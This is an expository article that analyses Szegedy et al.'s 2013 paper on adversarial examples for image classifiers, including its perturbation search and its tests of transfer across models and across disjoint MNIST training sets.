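# Szegedy et al. (2013) on Adversarial Examples That Generalise Across Models and Across Training Sets

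## The 2013 paper and how it made adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make a leading image-recognition network label photographs of other things as ostriches. Some of the images computed to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different pictures.

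Christian Szegedy, Ilya Sutskever and Dumitru Erhan of Google wrote the paper with Wojciech Zaremba and Joan Bruna of New York University, Ian Goodfellow of the University of Montreal, and Rob Fergus of New York University and Facebook. They posted the first version online on 21 December 2013 and the fourth on 19 February 2014. They presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference then in its second year, on 15 April 2014, according to ICLR's *conference program* (2014). Later work therefore often dates the paper to 2014. Ten years later, ICLR (2024) named it runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award for helping to start research into attacking and defending neural networks.

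Szegedy et al. also argued that a single unit in a network's upper layers carries no more meaning than a random combination of units. Their work on adversarial examples does not depend on that claim.

### Classifiers, losses and the two datasets

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes this function with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after applying a simple nonlinear function to it. The last layer typically gives a probability for every label, and the classifier picks the most probable one.

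Training adjusts the network's weights. It needs a training set, which is a collection of images with their correct labels, and a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. A common loss is cross-entropy, which Bell (2024) defines along with the other concepts described here in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*. When one label is correct, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and training repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. Researchers then measure the error rate on a test set of images kept out of training, to see whether the network can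 classify new images.

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss during training. Szegedy and colleagues used the penalty λ Σ wᵢ² / k, where the wᵢ are the connection weights, k is the number of units in the layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, which covers any measure that stops a network from fitting its training set too closely. Both λ and the number of layers are hyperparameters, which the experimenter chooses before training.

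Most of the paper's measurements use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges took the digits from a larger collection held by NIST, the US standards institute, and gave them a common size and position (*THE MNIST DATABASE of handwritten digits*). MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grey-scale image of a digit from 0 to 9, measuring 28 by 28 pixels.

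ImageNet is far larger and consists of photographs. *Pushing the envelope in deep visual recognition for mobile platforms* (2017) reports that the whole collection has more than 15 million labelled images in roughly 22,000 categories. Researchers usually use the name to mean the subset used in an annual competition, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) lists "sea snake", "sandwich" and "leopard" among the categories. The labels came largely from paid crowd workers.

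### The search for the smallest perturbation

Training holds the images still and moves the weights. Szegedy and colleagues did the reverse: they took a finished network, froze its weights and moved the pixels. Write x for an image with m pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), f for the classifier, l for a label that f does not give to x, and r for the perturbation, the change added to the image. The problem they set themselves was:

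minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of r, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The condition f(x + r) = l requires one particular wrong label, which makes the search *targeted*. An *untargeted* search allows any wrong label. The box constraint, x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ, keeps every pixel between black and white, so that x + r is a valid image.

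No standard method solves this directly. A classifier's label stays the same over most small steps and then flips, so the label gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The authors therefore replaced the demand for label l with a term that falls smoothly as the network comes to favour l:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss now measures the distance from the *wrong* label, so lowering it moves the image towards misclassification. The term c|r| penalises changes to the original image, and the positive number c sets the weight of that penalty relative to the loss.

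For a fixed c, they solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), which uses the slopes from its last few steps to estimate how the surface curves and so chooses better steps than plain descent. Methods of this kind need a lot of computation when there are very many unknowns. But Tabacof and Valle (2015), who repeated the procedure in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, pointed out that the unknowns here are pixels, and that an MNIST digit has 784 of them, while a network can have hundreds of millions of weights.

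The constant c sets the penalty on the size of the change r. If c is very large, the penalty pushes r towards zero and the label stays correct. If c is close to zero, distance hardly matters, and the optimiser finds whatever image the network most confidently labels l, however different it looks from the original. The useful value is the largest c for which the search still finds an image that the network labels l.

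Raising c can never lengthen the best perturbation. Let r₁ be the best perturbation at weight c₁ and r₂ the best at a larger weight c₂, with losses loss₁ and loss₂. Since r₁ is best at c₁, c₁|r₁| + loss₁ ≤ c₁|r₂| + loss₂. Since r₂ is best at c₂, c₂|r₂| + loss₂ ≤ c₂|r₁| + loss₁. Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves (c₂ − c₁)(|r₂| − |r₁|) ≤ 0. Since c₂ is larger than c₁, r₂ can't be longer than r₁, so the largest c that works gives the shortest perturbation that works.

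Szegedy and colleagues write that they looked for the "minimum c" that gives label l, but c multiplies the distance in their formula, so the minimum would pick out the most heavily altered images. They most likely confused two ways of writing the same formula. Dividing it by c gives |r| + (1/c) × loss, where the constant multiplies the loss and the smallest one that works is the right choice. Tabacof and Valle wrote it that way. They started from a tiny constant, doubled it until the search produced an adversarial image, and then repeatedly halved the gap between the highest failing value and the lowest successful one until it was negligible. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept c on the distance term when they restated the 2013 method, and correctly described the aim as finding the c that yields the closest adversarial example. The review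 *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also has c on the distance term, but it gets the direction wrong by describing a search that raises c until an adversarial example appears.

### Why the result is only approximate

Szegedy and colleagues noted that their method would find the closest adversarial example if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, so that every downhill path ends at the same lowest value. But a neural network's loss, as a function of the pixels, has many valleys. L-BFGS finds the bottom of one and may miss a closer adversarial example in another. Carlini and Wagner reduced this risk in their attack by restarting the search from several random points near the original image.

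The choice of loss also affects how small a perturbation the search finds. The 2013 paper does not specify the loss, though later authors usually took it to be cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST with randomly chosen target labels. Cross-entropy gave perturbations with an average length of 4.35, about a quarter longer than the 3.47 from the objective they preferred. They also report that DeepFool, an untargeted attack published after 2013, finds closer adversarial examples than the L-BFGS search does. A "minimum" distortion in the 2013 paper is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum, because closer adversarial examples may exist.

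### Measuring distortion

To compare perturbations, Szegedy and colleagues used the root-mean-square change per pixel, which this article calls distortion:

distortion = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and n the number of pixels. It is the Euclidean length of the perturbation divided by √n. An MNIST image has n = 784 and √784 = 28, so a distortion of 0.06 is a Euclidean length of 0.06 × 28 = 1.68. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels it amounts to a typical change of about 15 levels per pixel.

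The conversion matters because many later studies report only the Euclidean length, which grows with the size of the image. OverFeat, an ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle attacked, takes images of 221 × 221 pixels in three colours, or 146,523 values. The square root of that number is about 383, so a distortion of 0.0065 is a length of about 2.5. This is longer than the MNIST perturbation of 1.68, although the typical change to each value is about a ninth as large.

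### Adversarial examples for every image tried

Szegedy et al.'s first finding concerns only the source model, the network used to compute the adversarial example. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, the search produced an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

The MNIST networks included linear classifiers with no hidden layers, networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that first learns to compress and reconstruct its input). One linear classifier had an extreme weight decay, λ = 1, to test whether adversarial examples would still exist, and they did. The average distortion needed to reduce a model's accuracy on its training images to zero ranged from 0.058 for one of the networks with two hidden layers to 0.14 for the linear classifier with extreme weight decay.

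For photographs, Szegedy et al. attacked AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508, less than two levels on a 256-level scale. The paper's images misclassified as ostriches come from this experiment, and Szegedy et al. state that they picked the printed examples at random. The remaining network, QuocNet, had about a billion parameters and was trained on about ten million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a car detector on top of it, then altered pictures of cars until the detector no longer recognised them. They show these pictures but give no distortion figure for QuocNet.

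The network's errors depend on the direction of the change to an image, not just its size. When Szegedy et al. added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, many times the adversarial distortion, the digits became hardly readable, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly. The adversarial errors were surprising because researchers had generally assumed that a network that does well on new images would also correctly label anything very close to a familiar one. Szegedy et al. guessed that adversarial inputs are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image.

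Bell later rebuilt part of the MNIST experiment, with 300 adversarial examples per network. The search worked again, but the distortions were larger: 0.087 against the original 0.065 for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and 0.123 against 0.062 for the linear classifier with the weakest weight decay. Bell's networks were not exact copies, since Bell trained for a fixed number of passes through the data and Szegedy et al. trained until the weights settled. The choice of target label, which Szegedy et al. do not explain for MNIST, could also account for some of the gap. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the easiest wrong label needed a perturbation with an average length of 1.94 (a distortion of 0.069) and the hardest needed 6.03 (0.215). On ImageNet, Bell measured an average distortion of 0.0107 over 112 images for VGG16, a later network than AlexNet. The evidence that nearby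 adversarial examples exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular distance.

### The two generalisation claims

An adversarial example could have been a quirk of one network's weights, since retraining from another random start produces different weights. Szegedy and colleagues list two separate claims against this, that adversarial examples generalise across models and that they generalise across training sets.

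*Cross-model generalisation* means that networks "trained from scratch with different hyper-parameters" also misclassify a relatively large fraction of the examples. Szegedy et al. count the number of layers, the regularisation and the initial weights as hyper-parameters, so two networks of identical design are different models if they start from different random weights.

*Cross-training-set generalisation* means that networks trained from scratch on a training set that shares no images with the source model's also misclassify a relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples. This rules out the explanation that both networks learned the same accidental patterns from the same images.

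The abstract combines generalisation across models and across training sets into a single case, "a different network, that was trained on a different subset of the dataset". This leaves out the case where the design changes and the data stay the same. The wording is also looser than the definition in the body of the paper, which requires disjoint training sets, because different subsets can overlap.

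The search aims at one chosen label on the source model, but under both definitions an example transfers if the second network gives it any wrong label. Neither definition sets a minimum for a "relatively large fraction", and the phrase covers rates from 2% to 87.1% in the test across different models, and from 5.1% to 8.2% for unamplified examples in the test across disjoint training sets.

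## The 2013 test across different models

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples generalise across models by training six MNIST classifiers, computing adversarial examples on each and giving them to the other five. For every pair, they reported the share of the source model's adversarial examples that the target model misclassified. These shares vary widely, and similarity between the models explains only part of the variation. Some target models already misclassified many unaltered images, and some source models produced perturbations more than twice as large as others did.

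### The six classifiers

Three of the six models are softmax classifiers with no hidden layers. Each computes a score for every digit as a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, and the softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities. They differ only in weight decay, so they appear below as the weak-decay, medium-decay and strong-decay softmax.

Two more are networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. Their units use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sixth model is a softmax classifier on top of a sparse autoencoder, which represents each image with 400 units, most of them nearly inactive. Szegedy and colleagues trained the autoencoder first and left its layer unchanged when they added the classifier.

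| Model | Weight decay λ | Training error | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-decay softmax | 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Medium-decay softmax | 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Strong-decay softmax | 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| 100-unit sigmoid network | 0.00001 (last layer 0.000001) | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| 200-unit sigmoid network | 0.00001 (last layer 0.000001) | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
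| Autoencoder classifier | 0.000001 | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The strong-decay softmax is a poor classifier. The penalty on its weights is so heavy that it mislabels a fifth of its training images, while the sigmoid networks label all of theirs correctly. Among the softmax models, the distortion needed to cause a misclassification grows with the weight decay.

### The transfer rates

In the next table, each row is a source model and each column a target model. The first number in a cell, taken from the paper, is the percentage of the source's adversarial examples that the target misclassified. The number in brackets is that percentage minus the target's training error from the table above. The last two rows give the errors on images with random Gaussian noise instead of adversarial perturbations.

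| Source (distortion) | Weak softmax | Medium softmax | Strong softmax | 100-unit sigmoid | 200-unit sigmoid | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak softmax (0.062) | 100 | 11.7 (+1.7) | 22.7 (+1.5) | 2 (+2) | 3.9 (+3.9) | 2.7 (+2.1) |
| Medium softmax (0.1) | 87.1 (+80.4) | 100 | 35.2 (+14.0) | 35.9 (+35.9) | 27.3 (+27.3) | 9.8 (+9.2) |
| Strong softmax (0.14) | 71.9 (+65.2) | 76.2 (+66.2) | 100 | 48.1 (+48.1) | 47 (+47) | 34.4 (+33.8) |
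| 100-unit sigmoid (0.058) | 28.9 (+22.2) | 13.7 (+3.7) | 21.1 (−0.1) | 100 | 6.6 (+6.6) | 2 (+1.4) |
| 200-unit sigmoid (0.065) | 38.2 (+31.5) | 14 (+4.0) | 23.8 (+2.6) | 20.3 (+20.3) | 100 | 2.7 (+2.1) |
| Autoencoder (0.086) | 23.4 (+16.7) | 16 (+6.0) | 24.8 (+3.6) | 9.4 (+9.4) | 6.6 (+6.6) | 100 |
| Gaussian noise (0.1) | 5.0 (−1.7) | 10.1 (+0.1) | 18.3 (−2.9) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.8 (+0.2) |
| Gaussian noise (0.3) | 15.6 (+8.9) | 11.3 (+1.3) | 22.7 (+1.5) | 5 (+5) | 4.3 (+4.3) | 3.1 (+2.5) |

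The diagonal is 100% because the search continued until the source model got every image wrong. Any wrong digit counts as an error, so the table doesn't show whether two models make the same mistake.

### Errors the targets already made

Adversarial examples made for the weak-decay softmax raised the error of the medium-decay softmax by only 1.7 percentage points and that of the strong-decay softmax by only 1.5. Without subtracting the error on unperturbed images, transfer would look moderate, because the two models misclassified 11.7% and 22.7% of the adversarial examples. They already misclassify 10% and 21.2% of the same training images with no perturbation.

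Examples made for the strong-decay softmax were at the other extreme, causing error rates of 71.9% and 76.2% on the other softmax models, 48.1% and 47% on the sigmoid networks, and 34.4% on the autoencoder classifier. Subtracting the models' clean error rates leaves 33.8 to 66.2 percentage points.

Subtracting a target's clean error from its error on the perturbed images understates how often the perturbations fooled it, especially when the clean error is large. Suppose the target has clean error e, and the perturbations make it mislabel a share a of the images it had right and correctly label a share b of the images it had wrong. Its new error is e + (1 − e)a − eb, so the subtraction gives (1 − e)a − eb rather than a. For example, perturbations made for the medium-decay softmax raised the error of the strong-decay softmax by 14.0 points. The strong-decay softmax had labelled only 78.8% of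 the clean images correctly, so the perturbations made it mislabel at least 17.8% of those.

The transfer rates are also uncertain because Szegedy and colleagues probably computed them on a small sample, although they describe the test as covering the training set. A small sample is the most likely reason that two of the softmax models appear to do better under the weaker Gaussian noise than on clean images, with errors of 5.0% against 6.7% and 18.3% against 21.2%. Of the 42 percentages outside the diagonal, 40 are within a tenth of a percentage point of a whole number of images out of 256, while only about half would be by chance. For instance, 11.7% is 30 images out of 256, and 87.1% is 223.

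If the sample was 256 images, a rate near 20% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so most of the small differences in the strong-decay column could be due to chance.

Later researchers usually avoid the subtraction by choosing their images more carefully. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used only photographs that all five of their classifiers labelled correctly with at least 0.98 confidence. The clean error is then zero for every target, so any mistake is due to the perturbation.

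### Why transfer can run one way

The two sigmoid networks have the same number of layers and the same weight decay, and neither makes any errors on clean training images. The 100-unit network misclassified 20.3% of the examples computed on the 200-unit network, while the 200-unit network misclassified only 6.6% of those computed on the 100-unit network. On a sample of 256 images, that would be 52 against 17, too large a difference to attribute to chance. The difference is far larger between the weak-decay and medium-decay softmax models, where the error rate rose by 80.4 points in one direction and 1.7 in the other.

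A common explanation of transfer is that different models have similar decision boundaries. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) objects that similarity is symmetrical. Transfer rates that change when the source and target models are swapped therefore seem to count against this explanation.

Simple geometry removes most of the conflict. Take two classifiers that each separate two classes with a flat boundary, and an image that both label correctly. The image lies at distance d₁ from the source's boundary and d₂ from the target's. A minimum-distortion perturbation goes straight to the source's boundary, so its length is d₁. If θ is the angle between the directions that lead straight to the two boundaries, the perturbation moves the image d₁ cos θ towards the target's boundary. It fools the target only if

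d₁ cos θ ≥ d₂

The angle θ is the same whichever model is the source, but the ratio of the two distances inverts. For an adversarial example made on the strong-decay softmax to fool the weak-decay one, an image at the average distance from both boundaries needs cos θ to be at least 0.062 / 0.14 = 0.44, so any angle up to about 64 degrees is enough. In the opposite direction, cos θ would have to be about 2.3, which is impossible. Even if the boundaries were parallel, examples made on the weak-decay softmax would fool the strong-decay one only for images unusually close to the strong-decay boundary.

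Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, found one-way transfer between MNIST networks of the same architecture and attributed it to the steepness of their outputs. A given perturbation affects a steep model more, because the model's probability for the correct digit falls quickly as the pixels change. In the 2013 test, the search needs only a small perturbation to fool a steep model, so the model produces small perturbations as a source and is also fooled by small ones as a target.

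For the sigmoid networks, the distortions differ slightly in size, in the direction that would explain the difference in transfer. The 200-unit network's examples have an average distortion of 0.065, and the 100-unit network's examples have an average of 0.058. Szegedy and colleagues report only averages, so it is unclear whether a 12% difference in size could produce a threefold difference in transfer.

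### Large perturbations and similar models

The same geometry makes the sources hard to compare. Examples from the strong-decay softmax raised the error of its five target models by an average of 52 points, and those from the medium-decay softmax by 33. The averages for the other four sources were between 2 and 12 points. The two most successful sources also have the largest distortions, 0.14 and 0.1, while the others range from 0.058 to 0.086. A reader can't tell from these averages whether examples from heavily regularised models transfer better because they use directions that other models share or because the search changed the images more.

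Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, describe this problem in general terms. Fooling a robust source model takes a large perturbation, which will also fool any weaker model. The high transfer rate therefore doesn't make the robust model a good source, because the attacker could have fooled the weaker target with a much smaller change.

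The same problem arises when the autoencoder classifier is the target. Szegedy and colleagues called it the most resilient of the six, and it had the lowest error on examples from four of the five other sources. But fooling it directly took a distortion of 0.086, more than for either sigmoid network, and most of the perturbations it was tested on were smaller.

Some comparisons in the table do go against size, and these say more about the models:

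- On the 100-unit sigmoid network, examples from the autoencoder classifier had a transfer rate of 9.4%. Examples from the 200-unit network, with about three quarters of the distortion, reached 20.3%.
- On the weak-decay softmax, the medium-decay softmax was a better source than the strong-decay one, at 87.1% against 71.9%, although its perturbations were smaller.
- The weak-decay softmax needs about the same distortion as the sigmoid networks, but its examples fooled them only 2% and 3.9% of the time. Their examples raised its error by 22.2 and 31.5 points.

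The last of these is an asymmetry that average perturbation size can't explain. It may come from variation among images that the averages hide. The weak-decay softmax misclassifies 6.7% of its training images, so it probably classifies many others correctly by only a small margin, and a perturbation computed on almost any model might make it misclassify those. The sigmoid networks make no training errors and may have fewer such images.

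### Separating size from direction

Szegedy and colleagues rescaled all the perturbations to one size only in their test across disjoint training sets, not in their test across different models. Researchers have since controlled for size in several ways. The attack in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) fixes a direction on the source model, then increases the distortion in small steps until the image fools both models. This gives the smallest distortion that transfers, which doesn't depend on how robust the source model is.

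Maho and colleagues took this further by comparing the distortion needed along the source's direction with the distortion needed by two attackers, one with full access to the target and one who can only submit images and see the labels. Their score is 1 if the source's direction does as well as full access, 0 if it does only as well as submitting images, and negative if it does worse than that.

The simplest control is to apply the same limit to how much any pixel can change. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, describes this as common practice and uses a limit of 16 levels on the 256-level scale. Petrov and Hospedales ran each attack until it succeeded on most of the images, then clipped the changes to a series of limits, because an attack might otherwise seem more transferable "just because it changes the image more".

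In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) later trained weakly and strongly regularised versions of several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The strongly regularised models needed larger perturbations, as in 2013. But when Demontis and colleagues gave all the sources the same limit on perturbation length, the strongly regularised ones produced examples that transferred better on average. The limits were 1, 2 and 5, equivalent to distortions of 0.036, 0.071 and 0.179, which span the whole range in the 2013 table. The difference was statistically significant for all five kinds of model used as sources, over ten repetitions with new splits of the data.

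The high transfer rates of the strong-decay softmax therefore probably reflect both size and direction. The parallel isn't exact because Demontis and colleagues used two classes instead of ten and trained their source and target models on separate images.

The direction has a plausible explanation for linear models. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation. With the strongest regularisation, the classifier's weights pointed within about 4 degrees of the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. With the weakest, the angle was about 83 degrees, and the weights looked like random noise.

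A perturbation computed on a heavily regularised classifier therefore makes a 3 look more like an average 7. It has to be large, because it must cover much of the real distance between the two digits, and it changes features that any competent digit classifier is likely to use. Tanay and Griffin did not test transfer, but their account fits the strong-decay row well. They also argue that people can easily see the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST, which would make the images in that row weaker examples of an invisible change.

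The low rates in the table need similar caution, because a minimum-distortion search stops as soon as the source model gives the wrong label. The image then lies just over the source's boundary, and a model with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for how confidently the source must misclassify the image. In the experiments in *TREND* (2020), raising this setting from 0 to 30 increased both the transfer and the length of the perturbations. The 2% rate from the weak-decay softmax to the 100-unit sigmoid network thus applies to the shortest perturbations the search could find, and longer ones in the same directions might have transferred more often.

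### Gaps in the test

All six models trained on the same set of images, and the adversarial examples are altered versions of those images, so every target model had trained on the original of each example it received. The sigmoid networks' error on unaltered images is 0% for the training set and about 1.6% for the test set, so using test images would barely change their baseline. It could still change the transfer rate, which Szegedy and colleagues did not measure on test images in this experiment.

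The pairs also don't separate all the hyperparameters that the paper's definition lists. The three softmax models differ only in regularisation, but comparing a softmax model with a sigmoid network changes both the number of layers and the weight decay. The two sigmoid networks differ in the number of units per layer, which the definition doesn't mention.

No two models in the test differ only in their initial weights. Such a pair would be pointless for the softmax models, because their training loss with weight decay is convex, so training to convergence finds the same weights from any starting point. For the sigmoid networks, the starting point can affect the final weights, and the natural test would have been to compare two 100-unit networks with different random starts. Later researchers ran tests that varied only the random start.

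The table includes no convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they had no convolutional results for MNIST yet, but that their first qualitative experiments with AlexNet, a convolutional network, gave them reason to believe such networks "may behave similarly". They presented the six models in the table as a representative subset and reported consistent results on a wider variety of non-convolutional models. The evidence for transfer to other architectures comes mostly from later studies.

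### Comparison with random noise

*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014), from a talk to a machine-learning reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, says that adversarial examples caused much higher error rates on other networks than much larger Gaussian noise did. This holds for many cells of the table but not for the weak-decay softmax. Its examples produced errors of 2%, 3.9% and 2.7% on the three models that aren't plain softmax classifiers, while noise almost five times as large, with a distortion of 0.3, produced higher errors of 5%, 4.3% and 3.1%.

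Noise is also an easy baseline to beat. If every pixel changes independently with standard deviation s, the perturbation has a length of about 28s on MNIST, but it typically moves the image only about s in any one direction. Noise with a distortion of 0.3 has a length of 8.4 and moves the image about 0.3 towards a given flat boundary. The 100-unit sigmoid network's own adversarial examples needed an average length of 1.6. A perturbation can therefore do much better than noise even if it points only roughly in the target's most sensitive direction.

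The medium-decay softmax allows the cleanest comparison because its examples have an average distortion of 0.1, the same as the weaker noise. The noise caused no errors on either sigmoid network, while the adversarial examples caused error rates of 35.9% and 27.3%. Clean error and perturbation size can't explain that gap, so the direction of the perturbations must. Perturbations computed for a classifier with no hidden layers therefore also caused errors in networks with two hidden layers. Examples made for each sigmoid network also caused errors in the other, with distortions of only 0.058 and 0.065.

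The table shows that adversarial examples can transfer between models of different designs trained on the same images, but not that they usually do. Szegedy and colleagues recognised that the shared images might be causing the transfer.

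## The 2013 test across disjoint training sets

Models trained on the same images can share weaknesses that come from coincidences in those images. For instance, a faint mark near one edge might appear more often with 7s than with 9s. A perturbation that adds or removes the mark could then fool every model that relies on it, but not a model trained on other images, where the mark is unrelated to the digit.

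To test for this, Szegedy and colleagues ran a second experiment that included pairs of networks with no training images in common.

### Three networks and two halves of MNIST

Szegedy et al. split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, P1 and P2, and trained three sigmoid networks, each with two hidden layers and ten output units. They trained the first two networks on P1 and the third on P2. The first and third have 100 units in each hidden layer, while the second has hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. The names below give each network's hidden layer sizes and training half.

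| Network | Error on P1 | Error on P2 | Error on test set | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100 (P1) | 0% | 2.4% | 2% | 0.062 |
| 123-456 (P1) | 0% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.059 |
| 100-100 (P2) | 2.3% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.058 |

The three networks are about equally accurate, and fooling them took perturbations of nearly the same size. This makes the results easier to interpret than those of the first test, where accuracy and perturbation size varied widely.

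This time Szegedy and colleagues perturbed images from the test set, which none of the networks had trained on. All three networks misclassified about 2% of these images before perturbation. If the images had come from P1, two of the networks would have already learned the correct labels of the originals and the third would not, so a low error on those two could have been due to memorisation.

Szegedy et al. included the 123-456 network to study the combined effect of changing the design and the training data. It has about 157,000 connection weights, compared with 89,000 for a 100-100 network, but the same number of layers and the same kind of unit. These two designs differ much less than the softmax classifier and the sigmoid network in the first test.

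For each network, Szegedy et al. computed minimum-distortion adversarial examples, all of which that network misclassified, and tested the other two networks on them. They then rescaled the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1 and repeated the test. As a baseline, they added random noise to the images at each distortion level.

### Transfer rates at two sizes of perturbation

The next table groups the six pairs of networks by what differs between source and target. The transfer rates include the target's clean error. The last two columns give the target's error on noisy images.

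| What differs | Source | Target | Minimum distortion | Amplified to 0.1 | Noise of 0.06 | Noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes | 100-100 (P1) | 123-456 (P1) | 26.2% | 98% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Layer sizes | 123-456 (P1) | 100-100 (P1) | 6.25% | 96% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Training half | 100-100 (P1) | 100-100 (P2) | 5.9% | 43% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Training half | 100-100 (P2) | 100-100 (P1) | 8.2% | 27% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
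| Both | 123-456 (P1) | 100-100 (P2) | 5.1% | 22% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Both | 100-100 (P2) | 123-456 (P1) | 8.2% | 50% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Each network misclassified 100% of its own adversarial examples at both sizes.

At minimum distortion, five of the six transfer rates lie between 5.1% and 8.2%, whatever differs between the networks. The exception is the 26.2% rate from the 100-100 (P1) network to the 123-456 (P1) network. The apparent effect of the training data therefore depends on which network the perturbations come from. For perturbations from the 100-100 (P1) network, the rate falls from 26.2% on the target that shares its training data to 5.9% on the one that doesn't. For those from the 123-456 (P1) network, it falls only from 6.25% to 5.1%.

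All six rates are higher than the error that noise of similar size causes, but by only 2.7 to 6 percentage points for the four pairs with disjoint training sets.

When the perturbations are amplified, transfer rises to 96% and 98% between the two networks trained on P1, but only to between 22% and 50% between networks trained on different halves. Noise of the same size still causes errors of only 2.6% to 2.8%, so the direction of the perturbations must account for nearly all of the increase.

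Amplified perturbations from the 123-456 (P1) network fooled the other P1 network 96% of the time but the P2 network only 22% of the time. This gap is due to the directions of the perturbations rather than to the P2 network being harder to fool in general, since its own adversarial examples need an average distortion of 0.058, slightly less than those of either P1 network.

At minimum distortion, perturbations made for the 123-456 (P1) network fooled the 100-100 (P1) network only 6.25% of the time. Lengthening them to about 1.7 times their original size raised the rate to 96%. The two networks therefore shared most of the adversarial directions, but the minimum-distortion perturbations often did not reach the 100-100 network's decision boundary.

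### Changing the design as well as the data

Changing both the layer sizes and the training half did not consistently reduce transfer more than changing the training half alone. Amplified perturbations from the 100-100 (P2) network fooled the 100-100 (P1) network 27% of the time and the 123-456 (P1) network 50% of the time. In the other direction, perturbations from the 100-100 (P1) network fooled the P2 network 43% of the time, and those from the 123-456 (P1) network fooled it 22% of the time. The average is 35% for the pairs that differ only in training half and 36% for the pairs that differ in both.

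When the architecture differed as well as the data, transfer after amplification fell further in only one of the two directions. At minimum distortion, the corresponding rates are 5.9% against 5.1% in one direction and 8.2% against 8.2% in the other. Later accounts sometimes oversimplify this result. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, for example, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) write that Szegedy and colleagues found a further reduction in transfer.

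The 123-456 (P1) network seems to be an easier target and a poorer source than the 100-100 (P1) network, at least in exchanges with the network trained on P2. Its minimum distortion is only about 5% smaller, which is unlikely to explain a rate of 50% against 27%. The difference might come from the wider layers or from chance in how these particular networks trained. We can't tell which, because Szegedy and colleagues trained only one network for each condition.

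Amplified examples transferred 43% of the time from P1 to P2 but only 27% of the time from P2 to P1, even though the two networks had the same design and almost the same accuracy, and all the perturbations were the same size. This gap is unexplained, and it is a reason not to read much into any single cell of the table.

### The amplification formula

Szegedy and colleagues give the amplified image as

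x + 0.1 (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂

where x is the original image and x′ the minimum-distortion example. Dividing the perturbation by its norm keeps the direction and discards the size, and multiplying by 0.1 sets a new size.

The formula can't be right as printed if ‖·‖₂ means Euclidean length, as it usually does, because the amplified perturbation would then have a length of 0.1. On MNIST, that is a distortion of 0.1 / 28, or about 0.0036, roughly a seventeenth of the average minimum distortion. The amplified examples would be far too weak to fool even the source network, let alone every time.

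The results make sense if the norm is the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is how Szegedy and colleagues measure distortion elsewhere. Every amplified perturbation then has a distortion of exactly 0.1 and a Euclidean length of 2.8. This also matches their description of an increase from 0.06 to 0.1.

Szegedy et al. describe the change as an average increase of 40%, but an increase from 0.06 to 0.1 is 67%. For the three sources separately, the increases are 61%, 69% and 72%. They may have divided the difference of 0.04 by the final 0.1 instead of the initial 0.06. The error is small, but it understates the amplification, and the rates of 22% to 50% depend on perturbations two thirds longer than the ones the search found.

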